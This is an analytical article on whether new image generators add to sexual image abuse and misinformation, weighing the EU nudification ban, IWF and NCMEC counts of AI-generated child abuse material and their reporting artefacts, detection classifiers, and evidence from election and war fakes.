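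One day is too soon to judge a ban, but October's figures give a baseline. Over 6 million of the 38 million visits came from the EU. If EU visits fall to 3 million while visits from elsewhere stay at 32 million, the ban will probably have halved use in the EU. If visits from elsewhere instead rise to 35 million, Europeans may be hiding their location. That rise would be only 9%, so researchers would need several months of data to distinguish it from ordinary variation.

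Regulators may find intermediaries easier to reach than the sites. The Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes. According to Engadget, Apple and Google had removed other undressing apps from their stores before January 2026 but kept Grok.

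The European ban also covers more than sites built for abuse. Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making this material (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A developer of a general-purpose generator can't meet that requirement by pointing to the nine sites still online. For open-weight models, compliance will depend largely on whether regulators accept a safeguard that users can remove.

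### "The cat is out of the bag"

Kamachee and colleagues describe the argument that mitigation is pointless once one unsafe tool exists. If a careful developer filters its model, the argument goes, abusers will use a careless developer's model instead. The careful developer then pays for the safeguards and its honest users get a worse product, while victims gain nothing.

The argument has some force. People who wanted explicit pictures mostly ignored the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.x and kept using unfiltered models, and some went as far as organising to save Civitai's model variants.

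Kamachee and colleagues reply that, on the principle of harm reduction, a measure can be worthwhile even if many people get round it. They note that a substantial fraction of perpetrators are teenagers, often with little technical skill, who may give up at an obstacle that wouldn't stop an expert. Safeguards also prevent explicit pictures that nobody asked for, and they keep abusive tools marginal, so fewer people come to see them as normal. Deliberately removing a safeguard is also a clear act that the law can punish.

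What happened with Grok supports much of this reply. Millions of sexualised images appeared within days of the obstacles being removed, although determined abusers had always had tools. When X began to charge, the number dropped. However, Kamachee and colleagues mostly analysed open-weight models, and a developer can't start charging for a model that people have already downloaded. For those models, only hosting sites, app stores and search engines can put obstacles back.

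Kamachee and colleagues use research on digital piracy as evidence that obstacles work. They cite Smith (2023) as finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raises legal sales by 11 to 14%, and a 2017 review by Danaher and colleagues as evidence that people make more legal purchases when search engines rank pirate sites lower. The pirated copies were still online in both cases.

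A 14% rise in sales doesn't mean that piracy fell by 14%. In an invented market with 1,000 legal copies and 5,000 pirated ones, a 12% rise in sales would account for 120 fewer pirated copies, a fall of 2.4%, if every new buyer were a former pirate. The total fall could be much larger, because people who stop pirating and buy nothing don't appear in the sales figures. The studies show that small obstacles change behaviour, but they don't show what share of image abuse a similar obstacle would prevent.

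The piracy analogy is weaker in two other ways. Someone who can't find a pirated film can pay for it, but someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful alternative, and may either lose interest or search harder. A pirate also has to search again for each new film, while an abuser who has found a working tool can keep using it, so hiding tools is most effective at stopping people who haven't started.

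Closing sites seems to have failed in another case, studied by two of the same economists. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe a 2022 study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith of two large American sites for sex advertising, which closed in 2018 around the passage of new federal laws. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased significantly on offshore sites. But advertisers had depended on the closed sites for income, so they had a strong reason to find new ones. That makes them more like someone who runs an undressing site for profit than a teenager acting on an impulse, who is closer to the casual pirate.

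Piracy research also suggests that a crackdown has to cover many sites to work. In "The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior" (2020), Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang studied court orders that made British internet providers block pirate sites. Blocking only the Pirate Bay in 2012 did not increase legal viewing, because its users could easily go to other pirate sites. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014 did increase it. If undressing sites work the same way, taking down one of the ten largest will achieve very little, but taking down most of them at once could deter many casual users.

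## Counts of abuse and deception since 2022

Launches and closures show effects within weeks, while charities, hotlines and fact-checkers have counted abuse and deception for much longer. Their yearly totals cover every tool in use, so they don't isolate the effect of one release. The totals also change when the people counting search harder, redesign a form or get worse at recognising generated pictures. These problems weaken both a critic's argument from a rising total and a developer's argument from a flat one.

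### Up 154%, up 14% or down by a third

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, searches for child sexual abuse material online and works to get it taken down. Its analysts recorded 449,298 images of child sexual abuse in 2025 and judged 4,586 (1%) to be realistic AI images, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

Whether AI material increased that year depends on the unit counted. The table combines those figures with figures from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* and *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The two approximate figures for 2024 follow from the published percentages.

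| Realistic AI material found by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing any | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos | About 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,440 | +26,362% |
| Still images only | About 7,030 | 4,586 | −35% |

The rise in videos is far too large to come from analysts looking harder. It followed the release of HunyuanVideo and Wan, the first capable open-weight video generators, which suggests that the first capable tools of a new kind can add much abuse. The count can't show how much abuse Wan added beyond what HunyuanVideo already enabled, because it covers videos from every model.

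The number of AI still images fell by about a third in the year that OpenAI built an image generator into GPT-4o and Black Forest Labs published FLUX.2. Better generators presumably didn't reduce abuse. Some abusers may have moved to video, and a few very large collections may have inflated the 2024 figure, since the average report contained about 36 AI files that year and 16 the next. But in October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI images in six months than in the whole of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) puts the half-year figure at 6,310, nearly three times the 2025 rate.

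Analysts may also miss more generated pictures as the pictures improve. They identify AI-generated files partly by obvious mistakes and statements from victims, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). They also used to look for an overly polished style, but the IWF found in 2025 that this no longer worked because many generated pictures were as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs. A more realistic generator can therefore increase abuse without increasing the count. For example, if abusers posted 10,000 generated pictures one year and 15,000 the next, and analysts recognised 60% of the first set and 40% of the second, the count would be 6,000 in both years.

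Even with perfect recognition, the effect of a single release would be hard to detect in numbers this small. A new generator that raised reports by 5% would add about 25 to a yearly count of 491, but chance alone will often move that count by 20 or more in either direction.

### What 1.5 million reports contain

In the United States, companies that learn of suspected CSAM on their services must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

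Most of the reports in the 2025 total didn't involve new images. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, explained why in a January 2026 open letter, *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. The reporting form had one checkbox for "Generative AI", and companies ticked it for different reasons. Amazon ticked it when an automatic scan of its training data matched a file to a database of known abuse images. Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, and Pfefferkorn points out that none of them concerned AI-generated material. Many weren't CSAM, because Amazon had deliberately set its scan to accept loose matches. For six months, newspapers and at least one press release for a Senate bill had treated the total as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse material.

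Amazon said it was being cautious and knew of no case in which its models had generated CSAM, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. By the end of the year, Amazon had sent 1.1 million reports of CSAM. NCMEC has since published a breakdown.

| What the AI-related reports of 2025 concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
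| Users engaging with or altering an existing abuse file with AI, with no text request included | 145,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little detail to say what | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate material from an uploaded file and a text request | 30,000 |
| Training data at other companies | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat | 3,000 |

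NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI material. That equals the sum of the 145,000, 30,000 and 7,000 in the table, and only the 7,000 (about 4%) are reports of users who definitely had or made such material.

The 2024 figure of 67,000 includes every report with the box ticked, so it is not comparable with the 182,000. Without Amazon, the equivalent figure for 2025 is between 330,000 and 400,000, or five to six times the 2024 figure. Even this comparison may be unfair, because Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024 and some of those may be in the 67,000. Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. That was a reasonable reading of the first half of 2025, when everyone except Amazon sent about 105,000 AI-related reports, but the full-year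 figures make a substantial increase harder to rule out.

These reports also depend on where people try to generate the images. If a hosted model's filter blocks a request and the company reports the user, the total rises even though no image was made. If the same person then succeeds with an open-weight model at home, no company sees it. Better detection will therefore make a developer look worse in these statistics, and a developer that publishes its model's weights may not appear in them at all.

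Reporting rules can also change the totals. A 2024 law required companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking as well as CSAM. In 2025, reports of online enticement rose by 158% and reports of child sex trafficking by 323%, and NCMEC attributes part of both increases to the law. NCMEC also says that reports from Amazon and xAI became noticeably more useful in early 2026, so the AI-related figures for 2026 may change because of better reporting, even if the amount of abuse doesn't.

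In a narrower count, NCMEC's own staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, whereas the companies that sent the files had labelled just over 11,000. Staff labelled 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025, so AI-generated files made up at most about 1% of that year's total, similar to the IWF's share.

### Victims and abusers who come forward

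British children can use the Report Remove service to get sexual images of themselves taken offline. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the child believed someone had faked or manipulated, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Not all of these involved AI. But children usually know whether they posed for a picture, so this count depends much less on an analyst spotting signs of fakery.

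The count depends on children coming forward, and more of them are. The IWF announced that British under-18s had reported more sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In the United States, direct reports from victims to the CyberTipline more than doubled in 2025, to 5,700. If reports of every kind of image abuse are rising, some of the increase in reported faked images probably comes from greater willingness to report.

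Surveys avoid this problem by asking everyone. Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for a paper published in 2024. Of these, 2.2% said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes, and 1.8% admitted to doing it to others. Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in 2024. About 6% said they had been victims, and 2% said they had made such images. Most of those who had made them said they got the tools from an app store, though this group was only about two dozen people. The true rates may be higher, because victims may not know about pictures that stay on someone's phone and abusers have reason to lie.

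Thorn's survey found a higher rate, but that doesn't show growth because the survey covers younger people in one country. To measure growth, researchers would have to repeat the same survey. Two surveys of 16,000 people could reliably detect an increase from 2.2% to about 2.7%, but detecting a 10% rise, from 2.2% to 2.42%, would require roughly 70,000 people in each. Even surveys that large couldn't show which generator was responsible.

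### The work each new picture makes

Investigators have to examine each realistic new picture, so their workload depends on how many pictures exist. A developer who accepts that abuse is growing might still say that abusers could have made all of it with older tools, but that is a poor excuse for this kind of harm.

Analysts spend little time on copies of old photographs. Once they have confirmed that a file is abusive, software stores its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and recognises later copies automatically. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique. A newly generated picture matches no stored hash, and analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list. If this takes two minutes in total, the 45,000 extra images in the earlier invented example would take 1,500 hours, or most of a working year for one person.

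A new generator would add no work of this kind if it only replaced an old one and people made the same number of pictures. But someone who used to pass on a known photograph and now generates a new picture adds work, even though the number of pictures in circulation is the same. Investigators can quickly put aside a crude fake, but a convincing one may send them looking for a child who doesn't exist. In 2025 NCMEC escalated 53,000 reports, about one in 400 of those it received, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, and every realistic fake makes such reports harder to find.

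Better software can handle some of this. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether a picture that matches no known file might be CSAM, as part of a package described in OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. It includes a signal for pictures that may be AI-generated, and vetted organisations can use it for free. In a test on user-uploaded pictures, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer pictures than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

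Reviewers would have less to examine almost entirely because the new tool flags fewer innocent pictures. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 pictures a day, 300 of them abusive. The new one would flag 520, including the same 300, so reviewers would have 480 fewer to examine. Because they would still have to examine every abusive picture, a rise in abusive pictures from 300 to 780 a day would bring the total back to 1,000.

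Reviewers also can't use the AI signal to ignore generated pictures, because many show real children. NCMEC says that investigators had identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM by the end of 2025, and that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

A classifier also misses some abusive images, and it misses a larger share for some racial groups than for others. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups OpenAI reported. At those rates, the signal would miss about 387 of every additional 1,000 abusive images tagged as showing Black children, and 97 to 155 of every additional 1,000 for each of the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues praise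 OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other developers of such classifiers publish nothing comparable.

The classifier will probably also raise future counts. As more companies adopt this free tool for finding new material, they will report more of it, even if abusers make no more than before.

### How much misinformation uses AI pictures

Fact-checkers provide the longest record of deceptive images. In the 2024 study "AMMeBa", Dufour and colleagues had trained annotators review 135,838 fact-checks dating up to late 2023. Generated pictures were almost absent until early 2023, then quickly became a sizeable share of the manipulated images. But the share of false claims that relied on pictures of any kind didn't jump. This is consistent with people using generators in place of photo editors. However, fact-checkers can examine only so many claims, so the study couldn't have detected growth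 in the total amount of misinformation.

*'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024), a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that most viral misinformation about the 2024 US election used familiar methods, such as false text posts and real pictures taken out of context. Foreign influence operations more often paid actors to appear in staged videos. The year's best-known fake, a phone call imitating Joe Biden's voice, took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, yet nobody repeated it on that scale.

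Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms around major elections. That total includes misinformation on every subject, so if a tenth of it was political, AI's share of political misinformation could have been nearly 10%. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, found AI in about 6% of roughly 1,000 false claims about the 2024 election.

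In late 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They judged that most of the others would have been cheap to make without AI.

### Is supply the limit?

Simon, Altay and Mercier had predicted something like this a year earlier in "Misinformation reloaded?" (2023). They considered the fears that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader.

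They argued that a greater quantity of misinformation wouldn't create readers, because the internet already offers far more of it than people look at, and a small, very active minority consumes most of it, largely because it suits what they already believe. They also argued that better quality would make little difference, because people who spread misinformation have had photo editors for decades but seldom needed them, since a real photograph with a false caption works well enough. They thought the evidence that personalised messages are much more persuasive was weak, and that a tailored message would still have to reach its target.

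If deceptive material was never scarce, another image generator adds little to political deception by making such material easier to produce. The 2024 elections fit this argument well. After Donald Trump falsely said that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets, pictures of animals circulated, but they illustrated a story that had already spread without them.

A quiet election doesn't prove the argument, because people may have wanted to make fakes but found it harder to do so. Several experts told Tuquero that safeguards, new state laws and public warnings had helped, and both OpenAI and Meta had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of candidates. These restrictions can explain only part of the result, since PolitiFact easily got Meta AI to make pictures that supported the pet story, and open-weight models would have made others. Still, the 2024 election is not good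 evidence that safeguards are pointless. By 2026, any restriction on supply had weakened, as popular tools were making fake evidence of election fraud for testers.

Demand also isn't fixed. DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied more than 100 Facebook pages that each posted dozens of AI-generated pictures. The pages drew hundreds of millions of reactions, comments and shares, partly because Facebook's feed showed the pictures to people who had never followed the pages. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025) compared AI-generated posts with others among 91,452 posts that X users had flagged as misleading. The AI-generated posts tended to come from smaller accounts but were more likely to go viral. They were also more often entertaining, and slightly less believable and harmful, so a wide audience doesn't necessarily mean that many people were deceived.

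Wars are a harder case for the demand argument. In the first hours of an attack, millions of people want to see what is happening, and there may be little genuine footage. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify found that the three most viewed AI-generated videos together had more than 100 million views. People also passed off old footage and video game clips as the fighting, as they had in earlier wars, so some of the AI videos replaced other fakes. But a generator can depict a particular event that nobody filmed, which an old clip can do only by chance.

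A fake can also reach its audience without having the intended effect. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing, but she won by a large margin.

The argument largely doesn't apply to two kinds of deception. The first has to fool only one person. AppZen, which makes software for checking expense claims, told the Financial Times that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents it detected in September 2025, up from none a year earlier. An employee can hand a forged receipt straight to the accounts department, so distribution was never an obstacle, but making a good forgery used to take some skill. The 14% is a share, so it doesn't show how far the total rose, and where an employee would once have edited a receipt by hand, AI replaced one method of forgery with another.

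The other kind of deception is claiming that real material is AI-generated. In 2024 Trump said that a genuine crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters was AI-generated, and Mark Robinson, a candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI for a report about offensive comments he had made online. In March 2026, PolitiFact gave its worst rating to posts claiming that an AI video proved Israel's prime minister was dead. One more generator probably makes such claims only slightly more plausible, unless it is the first whose images ordinary people can't tell from photographs.

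### What was scarce before

Deceptive and intimate images differ mainly in what used to limit them. People could already make deceptive images with older methods, and the main limit was getting attention for them, so another generator should add little to this kind of misuse. Intimate images were limited by the skill and effort needed to make them, so a generator that is easier to use should add more.

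| Kind of image | Main limit before generators | What the counts did | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election misinformation | Attention | AI's share stayed small in 2024 | Good |
| War footage | Genuine footage of the event | A few AI videos drew huge audiences in 2025 | Poor, if attention is the only limit |
| Forged receipts | Skill and effort | AI's share rose from none to 14% in a year | Good, but the total is unknown |
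| Faked sexual images reported by British children | Skill and effort | Reports roughly doubled in 2026 | Good, but reporting also rose |
| AI stills of child abuse found by the IWF | Skill, for pictures of a chosen child | Fell by a third, then nearly tripled | Unclear |

The surge on X after Grok's one-click feature also fits the pattern. The IWF's still images are harder to fit to it. A vast amount of older abuse material was already in circulation, so generators may add little for people who would look at any of it and much more for those who want pictures of a particular child. The IWF counts files for both groups together, and it warns that one child may appear in many of them.

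Cutting the time it takes to make an abusive or deceptive image from an afternoon with a photo editor to a minute with an app may bring in many new abusers, while cutting it from a minute to ten seconds may bring in hardly any. The counts in the table mostly reflect the first change, but a generator released in 2026 usually makes only the second.

Counting differently would remove some of the distortion. A hotline could examine a random sample of the same size every month, using the same search methods, and regularly test its analysts on pictures known to be real or generated to measure how many generated ones they miss. It could then use the recognition rate to correct the two counts of 6,000 in the earlier invented example to the true 10,000 and 15,000. Companies could report attempts, finished pictures and training-data matches separately, and say how many users were involved. NCMEC told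 Pfefferkorn that it had begun a multi-year overhaul of its reporting system to collect clearer information, but that it still depends on what companies choose to send.
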